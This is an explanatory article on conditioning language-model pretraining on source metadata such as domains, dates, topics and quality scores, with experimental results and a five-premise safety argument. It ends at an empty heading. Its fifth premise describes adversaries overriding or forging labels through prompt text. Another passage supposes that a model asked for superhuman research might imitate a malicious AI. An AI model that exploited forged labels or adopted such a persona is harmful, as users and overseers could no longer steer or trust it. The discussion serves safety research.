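# Conditioning pretraining on source metadata as a route to safer models

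## What it means to condition pretraining on metadata

Metadata conditioning means training a language model on texts that each carry a descriptive label. The label may give the text's source website, its date and place of publication, its topic, or a score for how acceptable people would find it. Developers normally remove such information before training, so the model sees encyclopedia articles and forum jokes alike as unlabeled text to predict. Researchers first added labels back to control the style of generated text, and later to help models learn more from each training text. Some people who work on AI safety hope labels might also make models easier to steer and harder to fool, because the models would learn whose words they are predicting.

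### Predicting the next token

A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word that might follow. For example, a model in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) takes the words "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, the program draws one word from these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

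Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, fits these probabilities to a very large body of text. Nobody has to mark the right answers, because the correct next token is simply the one the author wrote. For each token the training program computes a penalty, the loss, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token that the model gave probability 0.9 costs about 0.11; one that it gave 0.3 costs about 1.20; a certain and correct prediction costs nothing. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, in whatever direction lowers the average cost. For a text x made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, with the upright bar meaning "given":

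p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

A model trained to predict text has learned a fact about Virginia Woolf if it can finish the sentence "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is". Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn biases in the same way: if it repeatedly meets professors called "he", it may come to associate the job with men. The loss measures only how well the model matches the text. If half the corpus continues a sentence one way and half another, the model minimizes its loss by splitting the probability between the two continuations, regardless of which is true.

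Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, give the example of web pages about Apple's Tim Cook, some of which are biographies and some of which are memes about how Tim doesn't cook any more. A human reader adjusts for the source without thinking about it, but standard pretraining treats both kinds of page as equivalent samples.

### Putting the label in

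Conditional training replaces p(x), the probability of a text, with p(x | c), the probability of the text given its label c. Every factor in the product above is then also conditioned on c. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes this for a model that is always given a "control code", a short label at the start of the text that names, for instance, Wikipedia or a particular Reddit forum.

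MeCo, the method of Gao and colleagues, puts a line with the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) describes a variant that encloses the label between two special tokens so that the model can detect where it ends. Both methods compute the loss over the document alone, so the model is trained to predict the text given the label, but not to predict the label itself.

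One exception is the large model described in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which was trained with a readable label giving content type, language, domain and source. The developers at first counted the label in the loss, then later masked it, on the hypothesis that the model had by then learned to use it. With the label in the loss, the model learns the joint probability of label c and text x, p(c) × p(x | c), and so learns how common each label is, whereas with the label masked it learns only p(x | c).

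A model learns to depend on the label because doing so lowers the loss, at least where the label adds information. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states this condition in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Without a label, the lowest attainable average loss is the entropy of the continuation given the context. With a label, it is the entropy given both the context and the label, which is never higher. The difference is the information that the label adds to the context. If the label only repeats what the opening words already made obvious, the difference is zero, and training doesn't push the model to use the label.

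### Source as a hidden variable

A model that never receives a label still has to reckon with sources, since the best next word depends on what sort of text it is continuing. The rules of probability fix how:

p(next token | context) = Σ over sources of p(next token | context, source) × p(source | context)

The overall prediction is the sum of the predictions appropriate to each source, each weighted by the probability that the context comes from that source. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) calls the source's prediction the likelihood and its weight the posterior. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) uses the same decomposition, but its hidden variable is a "concept" that the examples in a prompt share. A network that predicts well must behave as if it had computed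 the posterior, though nobody programs it in, and "belief about the source" is a convenient name for that.

Suppose a corpus has two sources, an encyclopedia and a joke site, and that after a certain phrase a certain word has probability 0.9 in the encyclopedia and 0.3 on the joke site. The opening of a text reads like an encyclopedia, so the belief in "encyclopedia" is 0.8. Then comes one joking sentence, and the belief falls to 0.2. (By Bayes' rule, a fall that large means the sentence was sixteen times as likely on the joke site as in the encyclopedia.)

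| Situation | Belief in "encyclopedia" | Probability of the word |
|---|---|---|
| No label, before the joke | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 |
| No label, after the joke | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42 |
| Encyclopedia label, before or after | 1 | 0.9 |

The word's probability nearly halves because a single sentence, the joke, changes the belief about which source the text comes from. The word's probability within each source stays the same. Castillo and colleagues, who use Wikipedia and Reddit as their two sources, remark that this belief "belongs to whoever writes the context". With the label fixed, the second factor drops out, so the joke can no longer change the prediction through it. The example also gives an idea of how much a label helps in training. Before the joke, knowing the source cuts the expected loss from about 0.53 to about 0.38, if one scores only whether the word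 comes next.

The bottom row simplifies in two ways. The first factor, p(next token | context, source), still depends on the context, so a joke inside an encyclopedia article can legitimately change what comes next in that article, but the example assumes that it doesn't. The row also assumes complete confidence in the label, whereas a network trained on a corpus with some wrong labels should give the labels less weight. An early safety proposal, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), therefore proposes that developers commit to using only genuine labels in training and make that commitment as obvious to the model as they can. On this view, developers may supply a false label at the time of use, as long as none ever appears in the training data.

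A model trained with labels can also be used to infer a passage's source from its text. Keskar and colleagues compute how probable a passage is under each control code to estimate which part of the training data it most resembles. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests inserting the date and web address at random points in training texts instead of always at the top. One could then insert the marker that opens a label anywhere in a passage and read the model's prediction of where the passage came from.

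### Kinds of label

Higuchi and colleagues define metadata as high-level information about a document's source, style or human preference that a reader can't directly observe in the document. Five kinds of metadata recur in the research.

| Kind | Example | How developers obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A web domain, a Reddit forum | Comes with the downloaded page |
| Time and place | Publication date, country | Comes with the page, or follows from its address |
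| Topic | Chemistry, football | A model reads the text and names it |
| Quality | A score for how informative the text is | A classifier, meaning a program that sorts or scores texts |
| Preference | "Good" or "bad", "deceitful" | A classifier for harm or acceptability |

Types of metadata overlap. A web address often reveals the country and topic as well as the publisher, and Keskar and colleagues point out that a made-up address can specify a date. Labels of the same type can also be more or less specific. "Reddit", for example, covers thousands of forums with different norms. *Beyond URLs* (2025) treats specificity as a separate variable.

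A label helps a model predict a text only when different sources would continue that text differently. *MAPLE* (2026), which concerns place labels for news, gives the example of the question "Who is the president?" The question has several correct answers, and a date or a country determines which one applies.

For safety, the most important distinction is between labels that describe a text and labels that evaluate it. A web domain identifies where a text came from without evaluating it. A preference label gives a judgment made beforehand, including any mistakes the classifier made. A model needs descriptive labels to work out for itself which sources are accurate, but evaluative labels are more direct when developers already know what they want it to avoid.

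### Labelling compared with other methods

Filtering removes unwanted text from the corpus before training, while labelling keeps the text and marks it. *Beyond Safe Data*, by Li, Tang and colleagues, says that most safety work at the pretraining stage has either filtered the data or rewritten unsafe passages into safer ones, and objects that a model can still assemble unsafe behaviour from harmless pieces. A November 2023 essay, *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, argues for labelling. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe.) It reasons that a model with no examples of bad behaviour has to extrapolate when it meets some, whereas one trained on marked examples has learned to tell bad behaviour from good. The drawback of labelling is that the knowledge stays in the model, which matters if the text is, say, a recipe for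 a weapon.

Fine-tuning comes after pretraining, when the model has already learned to continue every sort of text in the corpus. In instruction tuning, a common form, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it further on requests paired with suitable responses. Castillo and colleagues put fine-tuning's share of training tokens at the final 1%. Labelling starts earlier, while the model is still learning from the corpus. It is also slower to revise, because changing the set of labels may require pretraining again.

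A system prompt, the text a chatbot's operator places out of sight before the user's message, usually to set a role and tone, looks most like a label. It also works by ordinary conditioning. But a label appears before many texts during pretraining and comes to mean whatever those texts have in common, while a system prompt is usually new text that the model interprets using what it learned elsewhere. The essay offers the intuition that behaviour instilled consistently during pretraining will hold up better than behaviour requested in a prompt.

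### The safety case in five premises

No single work sets out the whole argument that labels make models safer. The version below is a reconstruction from several works, and one part of it can be wrong even if the others are right.

1. **Labels make models learn source-specific behaviour.** In place of one blend, the model acquires a way of continuing text for each source. Gao and colleagues argue that treating all sources alike makes it harder for a model to bring out the right behaviour for a task, such as humour for one and factual accuracy for another. The loss favours separation wherever the label is informative, so this is the premise with the firmest grounding in theory.

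2. **Labels keep unwanted text from shaping default behaviour.** Default behaviour is what the model does when nobody supplies a label. The hope is that abuse marked as abuse stays attached to its mark. The mixture identity gives no support here. Without a label, the ideal prediction is again the weighted sum over all sources, abusive ones included, each with whatever weight the context gives it. The premise therefore needs an extra fact about how networks store what they learn, or else a developer who makes sure that a good label is always present.

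3. **Models learn which sources deserve belief.** Conditional training rewards faithful imitation of each source, errors and all. Trust would have to arise in some other way: claims from one source keep agreeing with the rest of the corpus, claims from another keep clashing with it, and that record comes to govern which claims the model internalises, meaning treats as true when it later answers related questions. A neighbouring proposal doesn't leave this to chance. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a system whose training data admit measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results as facts, and record everything else as an event in which someone said something, somewhere, at some time. The system then estimates the probability that a statement is true, where an ordinary model estimates which words come next. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026),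 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the formal version, and they specify the conversion of raw text as a set of requirements, without a finished algorithm. Ordinary source labels supply the "who said it" and leave the training objective as it was.

4. **Users can steer by label.** Supplying a chosen label at the time of use, known as conditional inference, should bring out the behaviour that goes with it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the case of someone who asks for a future research post and wants a serious one; a date and a trusted web address should rule out an April Fools' parody. The same work warns about asking for too much. A superb chess game from 1990 was almost certainly the work of people, and one from 2022 almost certainly the work of a machine. A model asked for research far beyond what humans produce may likewise predict what an AI would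 write, possibly one with bad intentions, and a respectable web address would not obviously prevent that.

5. **Adversaries cannot easily override or forge the label.** To override a label is to write text so suggestive of another source that the model drifts towards it anyway. To forge one is to type it. If labels are ordinary text, anyone who can write in the prompt can attempt both, which is why Castillo and colleagues give the label a separate channel that the text cannot write to. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls date and address labels helpful but "not bulletproof", since a capable model may recognise that people can compose prompts with invented metadata. The 2023 essay, for all its optimism, concedes that resistance to skilled and deliberate attack is likely to be hard, because the scheme rests on classifiers and carefully chosen inputs can fool them.

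## Labelling documents by source: the methods and what they gain

### CTRL and the control of style

Salesforce Research built CTRL in 2019 so that users could choose what kind of text the model writes. With 1.63 billion parameters, it was the largest publicly available language model at the time. It was trained on 140 GB of text, including Wikipedia in four languages, Project Gutenberg's books, Amazon reviews, news and posts from 45 Reddit forums. Keskar and colleagues cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and began each sequence with a code for the collection it came from. A second code could add detail, such as a star rating after the code for reviews. Pages from a general web collection began with their full URL.

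The same opening words then led to different texts depending on the code. After "A knife", the Horror code produced a scream and a weeping spider, while the Reviews code produced a satisfied customer's four-star rating. Invented web addresses also worked. One in CNN's style, containing "us-president" and a date in 2007, produced a story about George W. Bush. Changing the year to 2014 produced a story about Barack Obama, and changing it to 2018 produced one about Donald Trump.

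Keskar and colleagues judged CTRL by samples like these. They did not train a twin without codes, so CTRL offers no evidence on whether labels help a model learn. It does offer an early warning about what a model learns from them. To find which source a passage x most resembles, they applied Bayes' rule to each code c:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) × p(c)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and p(c) is the weight each source gets before anyone looks at the passage. Keskar and colleagues gave all sources equal weight, because weights based on the real amounts of text favoured the largest collections too heavily. CTRL rated the sentence "Global warming is a lie." as most typical of the forums r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy and r/science, in that order. Without the full stop, r/eli5, a forum for simple explanations, moved to the top. CTRL had learned how each community talks, but Keskar and colleagues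 warn that its ranking does not measure truth. They point out that CTRL often matched contradictory statements to the same forums.

### MeCo's recipe

CTRL always needs a control code. Gao and colleagues at Princeton University designed MeCo ("Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown"), a three-step procedure, to produce a model that also works without one. They also had a different goal, to make the model learn more from the same amount of text.

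1. Take the domain name from the address of each web page. For Wikipedia's article on Bill Gates, that is en.wikipedia.org. Most pretraining corpora come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so the addresses are usually there already and cost nothing.
2. For the first 90% of training, write "URL:" and the domain name above each page, and compute the loss on the page alone. In early trials, counting the label in the loss made the models slightly worse at later tests.
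3. For the last 10%, the cooldown, train on pages without labels. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, continues down its planned curve as if nothing had changed.

Without a cooldown, a model that saw labels until the end of training averaged 50.3 on tests without labels, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model. A cooldown of 20% worked about as well as one of 10%, and 30% was a little worse. Scattering the unlabelled 10% throughout training, instead of saving it for the end, gave an average of 56.4, compared with MeCo's 56.7.

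### What MeCo gained

Gao and colleagues tested their models on ten sets of multiple-choice questions about science, general knowledge and common sense. Each question came after five worked examples and carried no label. For the main comparison, they trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens from DCLM, a web corpus that its makers had already filtered for quality. The other rows show runs that changed the size of the model or the corpus.

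| Parameters | Corpus | Standard | MeCo | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 51.5 | 51.7 | 0.2 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 55.7 | 56.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 59.2 | 59.8 | 0.6 |
| 8 billion | DCLM | 57.8 | 58.4 | 0.6 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 53.2 | 54.0 | 0.8 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 1.1 |

(The 8-billion-parameter models saw only 80 billion tokens, which is why they score below the 3-billion ones.)

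Standard training needs substantially more data to match this one-point gain. A standard model of 1.6 billion parameters needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. MeCo reached the same score with a third less data and about 1,540 GPU hours instead of 2,300. The paper's headline figure of 33% comes from this comparison, which covers only one model size and one corpus. For comparison, Gao and colleagues also trained a standard model on only the best 70% of a larger pool of DCLM pages, as judged by a classifier, and it averaged 56.0.

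Each score comes from a single training run, because pretraining is expensive. To estimate the noise, Gao and colleagues took the standard model at 90% of its training and finished it three times on different data. The average scores were 55.5, 55.6 and 55.7, which suggests the noise is small. But the three runs shared the first 90% of their training, so complete runs from scratch would probably differ by more.

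The individual tests are also much noisier than the average. The standard model's score on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, fluctuated between 43.8 and 50.2 during training. Most of MeCo's one-point lead comes from that test, where it gained 5.2 points, and from TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, where it gained 3.3. MeCo did worse on three of the ten tests. The consistency of its lead is evidence of a real effect. MeCo was ahead in all six comparisons in the table, and in the main experiment it led at every checkpoint from 32 billion tokens onwards.

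MeCo's lead does not appear in its perplexity on unlabelled text. Perplexity, a standard measure of prediction, is the exponential of the average loss per token, which training minimizes, so lower is better. MeCo's perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the standard model and 12.9 for the standard model trained on 240 billion tokens. MeCo therefore answered questions as well as the longer-trained model but predicted unlabelled text no better than the shorter-trained one. The argument that labels must help because they lower the loss applies only while the label is present, so it does not explain this result.

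Part of the benefit may depend on how developers arrange the training data. Several documents usually share one training sequence, and the model can draw on earlier, unrelated documents unless developers block this. Gao and colleagues blocked it in their main experiments. When they allowed it, the standard model's score fell from 55.7 to 55.0, while MeCo's fell only from 56.7 to 56.6. They suggest that the address helps the model handle the irrelevant text that comes before a document. If so, labels help more when developers don't keep documents separate in this way.

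### What the label has to contain

Gao and colleagues then repeated the main experiment with other labels in place of the domain name.

| Label | Example | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.7 |
| Web suffix | org | 56.2 |
| Domain name, top 2% of sites only | en.wikipedia.org, or "unknown" | 56.3 |
| Domain name, top 0.2% of sites only | en.wikipedia.org, or "unknown" | 56.4 |
| Topic written by a model | Technology leader biography | 56.6 |
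| Domain name | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Domain name, hashed | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
| Full address | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 |

The hashed labels are the most informative of these. Hashing replaced each domain name with a random string, the same one for every page from that site. A readable name like "wikipedia" lets the model use what it may have learned about the site from other pages. Removing that information didn't change the score, so telling the model which documents come from the same site is enough to produce this gain.

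That weakens the interpretation that MeCo works because the model recognizes better websites and learns more from them. The experiment doesn't show that the model does this, but it doesn't rule it out either, because a model could learn from the pages themselves that the site behind 7dsjuj3a-olp0 is factually reliable. Gao and colleagues leave two possibilities open. The model may come to favour documents from useful sources, in effect adjusting the mixture of its own training data, or the groups may merely help it organize what it learns, without distinguishing sources by quality. Either account would produce the scores in the table, so they aren't evidence for the third premise of the safety case, that models learn which sources deserve belief.

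The web suffix is a poor label, presumably because ".com" and ".org" group together unrelated sites, but it still beat no label by half a point. Keeping the names of only the most common sites also lost part of the gain, even though the top 2% of sites supply 65% of the text, so the names of small sites seem to help too. DCLM has a very long tail, and Wikipedia, its most common source, accounts for just 0.256% of its documents. These differences are only a few tenths of a point between single runs, so the order of neighbouring rows means little. It is safer to conclude that every label tried did better than none.

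Model-generated topic labels worked about as well as domain names, even though they describe a page's content, not its publisher. Gao and colleagues included them only for analysis, because generating them took roughly as much compute as training the model. If topics work equally well, the efficiency gain is not specific to source labels.

### Two studies from Lausanne

*URLs Help, Topics Guide*, from the Swiss university EPFL, reached the narrower conclusion that web addresses speed up training but quality scores and topics don't. Its models had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a classifier selected as educational. They trained on a shuffled mix of nine labelled documents to every unlabelled one from start to finish, with no cooldown. The label was the full web address, a quality score, or one of 576 combinations of topic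 and format, such as "health" with "knowledge article".

With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained on addresses averaged 47.8 over nine tests, against 46.7 for standard training. With no examples, the lead shrank to 0.2. The model matched the standard model's final score after 60 billion tokens, 40% fewer than standard training used. Models trained with quality scores or topics as labels averaged 46.6 and 46.7. The EPFL researchers also trained a model with only the two special tokens that normally enclose a label. It scored 46.7, so the gain doesn't come from having a marker at the start of each document. Nor does it come from the length of an address, because adding the quality score to the address lowered the average to 46.1, below standard training.

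*Beyond URLs*, a second EPFL study by an overlapping team, revised the finding. Using the same model and corpus, it found that quality and topic labels both helped when they were finer. FineWeb-Edu's quality scores run from 0 to 5. The earlier experiment had rounded them to whole numbers, and since the corpus admits only pages that round to 3 or more, the label could take just three values. The new study kept one decimal place. It also replaced topics chosen from a fixed list with open-ended phrases written by a language model.

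| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, whole numbers | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, one decimal place | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, fixed list | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five learned tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 | |

The standard model again averaged 46.7. Scores above that are means over three random seeds, which makes them more reliable than the Princeton figures, although the standard model's own score was not averaged in this way.

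The study's explanation is that labels speed up training when they draw fine distinctions. For labels placed before the text, the results within each type of label fit this explanation, but it seems weaker across types. A quality score with one decimal place helped despite having only about 25 possible values on this corpus, while the fixed list of topics and formats, which has 576, didn't help. The number of groups therefore can't fully explain the results, and what the documents in each group have in common must matter too.

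For the last row of the table, the researchers added five new tokens to the vocabulary and put the same five in front of nine-tenths of all sequences. These tokens carry no information about a document and can't group documents, yet the model still gained 0.4 points. The model's attention to them (the weight it gives them when it computes its predictions) varied with the quality of the document, but showed no similar pattern for topic or format. The model may have used the tokens to keep track of quality. The 0.4-point gain deserves some caution because the baseline comes from one run, but if it holds up, some of the benefit credited to metadata comes from giving the network extra tokens to compute with.

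### Why the findings differ

The Princeton and EPFL results on topics no longer conflict. Gao and colleagues asked a language model for a short free-form description of each page and found a gain of 0.9. The first EPFL study used a fixed list of topics and found no gain. The second used the same language model as Gao and colleagues to write free-form descriptions, with a very similar prompt, and found a gain of 0.6.

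The EPFL team's result from repeating MeCo itself is harder to explain. Their MeCo model averaged 46.7, the same as standard training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* mentions differences in the data, the models and the test software as possible reasons. The data can't be the full explanation, because addresses helped on the same corpus when labelled and unlabelled documents were mixed throughout training.

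The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference between the two groups' results. EPFL's nine tests do not include OpenBookQA or TruthfulQA, which supplied most of MeCo's lead in the main experiment. On the eight tests that both groups used, the main MeCo model leads by an average of only 0.2 points. Across all six Princeton comparisons, the average lead on those tests is always positive, ranging from 0.1 to 0.7 points, but an effect that small could easily disappear in a single run.

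The learning rate may also have mattered. It peaked at 0.003 in most of the Princeton runs and at 0.0003 at EPFL. A cooldown comes at the end of training, when the rate is close to its lowest, so EPFL's cooldown changed the model in much smaller steps and may not have got it used to text without labels. This is a conjecture, and Princeton's largest model is evidence against it, because it gained 0.6 points with a peak rate of 0.0005, not far above EPFL's. An experiment that varied only the schedule and the learning rate on one corpus could settle the question.

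Both groups agree that a faster fall in training loss is a poor guide to how useful a label is. *Beyond URLs* explains why this is so for web addresses. The part after the domain name often summarizes the page, for example by repeating an article's headline, and a model can copy those words when it predicts the text. Training with that part alone lowered the loss almost as quickly as training with the full address, but the resulting model did worse on the tests. Attention was also a poor guide. The model gave much of its attention to the "https://" at the start, which is the same on nearly every page, but training with that part alone brought no gain.

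### Labels after the text

The right-hand column of the table above comes from a different use of metadata, in which the label goes at the end of the document and its tokens count towards the loss. The model therefore has to predict the label from the preceding text. This is an additional training task rather than conditional training, because the label comes too late to influence how the model processes the text.

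Training models to predict metadata placed at the end of documents helped somewhat. With free topic descriptions or rounded quality scores there, models trained on 80 billion tokens matched standard training on 100 billion. A finer quality score did worse at the end than the rounded one. *Beyond URLs* suggests that predicting the finer score used too much of the model's capacity. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off a model's internal activations, offer some support for this. Probes on the model with the finer score did slightly better at judging quality and worse at recognizing topics. Putting an address in front and a quality score at the end did no better than the address alone.

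The first premise of the safety case is that a model learns a separate way of continuing text for each source. If a label the model never sees in advance can also speed up learning, the efficiency results don't prove this premise. The labels may only have made the model notice something useful about its documents.

Probes provide more direct evidence of what information the model represents. The EPFL researchers trained probes to identify the author of a newspaper article, the topic of a page and its quality score, and those trained on the standard model were the least accurate at all three. Probes on models trained with addresses did particularly well on author and quality. Training with addresses therefore seems to give a model a clearer internal record of a page's quality, meaning how educational a classifier would rate it. The probes don't show whether the model treats high-scoring pages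 as more reliable, and a page that sounds educational may be inaccurate.

### When the label is present at the test

The Princeton and EPFL scores discussed so far come from prompts without labels, whereas *MAPLE* measures what labels add when they are present at test time. It trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on news, with the address, country and continent above each article. The labelled models needed fewer tokens to reach any given perplexity, and a single labelled model covering four continents predicted news from each continent better than the same model trained without labels. Since the test articles were also labelled, some of this improvement may come simply from the information in the labels.

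A second experiment avoids that problem by giving the label to both models. It uses 1,700 questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and asks each question for two countries. A model passes a question if its preference moves towards the right answer for both countries. With 3 billion parameters, the model trained on labels passed 24.1% of the questions, and the model trained without them passed 21.4%. At 1 billion parameters the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%. Labels in pretraining therefore make a label in the prompt more effective, but a model trained without labels can already make some use of the word "Japan" at the top of a prompt, and tripling the size of the model improved the pass rate far more than labelling its data. On plain accuracy for the same kind of question, a model with labels in both training and prompt beat one with no labels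 at all by 9.2 points at the larger size and 6.7 at the smaller, but that comparison mixes the effect of the training with the effect of the prompt.

### Labels in a large commercial model

All these experiments used small models and, by current standards, little data. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes labelling at a much larger scale. The Chinese company StepFun trained this model on 17.2 trillion tokens, about a hundred times as many as MeCo's main experiment. It has 196 billion parameters and uses 11 billion of them for each token. Every training example begins with the string described earlier, which gives its content type, language, domain and source.

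StepFun stopped counting the label in the loss after roughly 3.8 trillion tokens, a little over a fifth of the total. Gao and colleagues had found it slightly better to leave the label out of the loss from the beginning.

StepFun uses labels because they make the text that follows easier to predict. This lowers the loss, but in the smaller experiments loss and test scores often didn't improve together. StepFun's label also combines several kinds of metadata, and in EPFL's experiments such combinations lost the benefit that an address had on its own. The label may still have helped, because its fields differ from EPFL's and results at 1.5 billion parameters may not hold at 196 billion. StepFun trained otherwise similar models to compare attention mechanisms but reports no such comparison for the labels, so the model's good results can't be credited to them.

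StepFun also combined labels with filtering. Six classifiers sort its web pages into five quality tiers, and the final training recipe excludes the lowest two.

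## What happens when the label is missing

Most people type a question into a language model without adding a source label, so a model trained with labels must usually work without them. If every training text had a label, an ordinary prompt is unlike anything in the training data, which can cause problems. If only some texts had one, the model has been trained on unlabelled text, but it can still have trouble because it has had less training than an ordinary model in inferring the kind of text from the words alone. The first problem is easy to fix, but the second is harder to detect and matters more for safety.

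### Models that never saw unlabelled text

Without its cooldown, the MeCo model of Gao and colleagues averaged 50.3 on unlabelled tests, against 55.7 for standard training. Two of the ten tests account for about three-quarters of the difference. CommonsenseQA fell from 64.8 to 37.2, and ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, fell from 42.7 to 28.8, close to the 25 expected from guessing. The model lost only 2.7 points on ARC-Easy, an easier set of the same kind, and gained 5.8 on TruthfulQA.

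The scores probably fell because every page in training had begun with an address and the prompts did not. The model did not lack context, since every question came after five worked examples. Leaving the address off one training page in ten brought the two scores back to 63.7 and 43.1, and MeCo's cooldown did about as well.

The collapse does not always happen. In *MAPLE*, some models trained only on labelled news from a single continent predicted unlabelled articles slightly better than models trained without labels did, though not as well as they predicted labelled ones. But this result is for perplexity, which was a poor guide to test scores in MeCo. The unlabelled articles also kept their titles, so they were probably closer to the training text than a bare question is.

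### A toy language with 32 sources

Nobody can list all the sources on the web or say exactly how much a passage reveals about its own. Higuchi and colleagues therefore invented a language in which both are known. They used probabilistic context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing one symbol with several others. Where more than one rule applies, chance decides. A sentence starts as a single symbol and grows level by level. Here is a made-up example with two levels and two rule sets for each:

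| Level | Rule set 0 | Rule set 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | S → A B | S → B A |
| Bottom | A → x x, or A → x y; B → y y x | A → x y x; B → y x |

The label gives the rule set used at each level. Under the label "0, 0", S becomes A B. A then becomes "x x" or "x y", depending on a coin toss, and B becomes "y y x", so the sentence is xxyyx or xyyyx. Under the label "0, 1", the sentence can only be xyxyx.

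Suppose a sentence begins "x y". With the label 0, 0, the next symbol must be y. Without a label, the sentence could have come from grammar 0, 0 or grammar 0, 1. Grammar 0, 1 always starts this way and grammar 0, 0 only half the time, so by Bayes' rule their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The next symbol is therefore x with probability 2/3, and seeing it identifies the grammar.

The real experiment had five levels with two rule sets each, making 32 equally likely grammars, each standing in for a source. Every rule turns one symbol into two or three, so sentences run from 32 to 243 tokens. Five label slots came before each sentence. Higuchi and colleagues trained models whose labels revealed 0, 1, 3 or 5 levels, leaving 32, 16, 4 or 1 possible grammars, and filled the unused slots with a neutral mask token. They also masked all five slots in a random half of the training texts and when testing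 the models without labels. The models had therefore seen plenty of unlabelled text in training, so unfamiliarity with it cannot explain the results that follow.

### The same loss but weaker recognition

Without labels, all the models predicted text equally well. Higuchi and colleagues measured the loss at five positions in the sentence, from the first token to around the fiftieth, and the models' losses never differed by more than 0.0005. The models' confidence also matched their accuracy equally well. When the labels were present, the models trained with them did much better.

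Probes for the rule sets showed that training with labels had made the models worse at recognizing a source from a short passage, a difference that did not appear in the loss. Given only five tokens, the probes did about as well as chance on models whose labels had revealed three or five levels, and clearly better on the model trained without labels. By 50 or 100 tokens, the gap had largely closed.

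In the third test, each model was given the opening of a sentence and wrote the rest. The scores are the proportion of finished sentences that were grammatical.

| Levels revealed in training | 1-token prompt | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| 3 | 0.000 | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

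The fall from 0.810 to 0.000 at five tokens probably exaggerates the harm. After a single token, even the model without labels scored zero. The model with one-level labels scored 0.200 with a standard deviation of 0.400, which is exactly what one perfect score and four zeros would give. Such all-or-nothing results suggest that the models always wrote the most probable next token, so the same prompt always led to the same sentence. If so, a small shift in the probabilities could turn a whole group of sentences from right to wrong, which would also explain why the loss stayed the same.

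The score is also a weak measure of whether a model kept to one source, because any sentence that the pooled rules allow will pass, even one that mixes rule sets. In the small example, "xxyx" would pass, although no single grammar produces it. The probes have neither problem, so they are better evidence that the models recognize sources less well.

### Why labels help with long prompts and hurt with short ones

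Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern using the two factors in the mixture identity. The first is knowledge of how each source continues a text, and the second is the estimate of which source the prompt came from. A labelled text trains the model only on the first, because the label already identifies the source. Training on labelled texts should therefore make a model better at continuing each source but give it less practice at telling sources apart.

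In the small example, a model that had learned every grammar perfectly but could not judge which was more likely would give x and y equal probabilities after "x y". The correct probabilities are 2/3 for x and 1/3 for y. After one more symbol, only one grammar fits, so this weakness no longer affects the model's predictions.

At five tokens, the outcome depends on the estimate of the source. At ten, it depends on the label. The model with three-level labels already leads the one without labels by 0.05, while the fully labelled model trails it by 0.09. By 25 tokens, the prompt reveals enough about its source for the first factor to dominate, and the models with one-level and three-level labels lead by 0.06 to 0.07. The fully labelled model never leads by more than the margin of error. Higuchi and colleagues conclude that developers should not put more information in a label than the model could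 infer from a typical prompt.

The theory is an interpretation of the results, and it fits two of them poorly. Under the theory, the loss is unchanged because a gain in one factor offsets a decline in the other. But the balance between the factors should shift along the sentence, and the loss was unchanged at every position, including the sixth token, where a poor estimate of the source ought to hurt. Perhaps the source matters little for the next token but a great deal for the sentence as a whole. The theory also doesn't explain why the damage is so severe. These models still had to infer the source in half of their training texts, and halving the practice would normally make a model somewhat worse, not reduce it to chance.

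### From the grammar to real text

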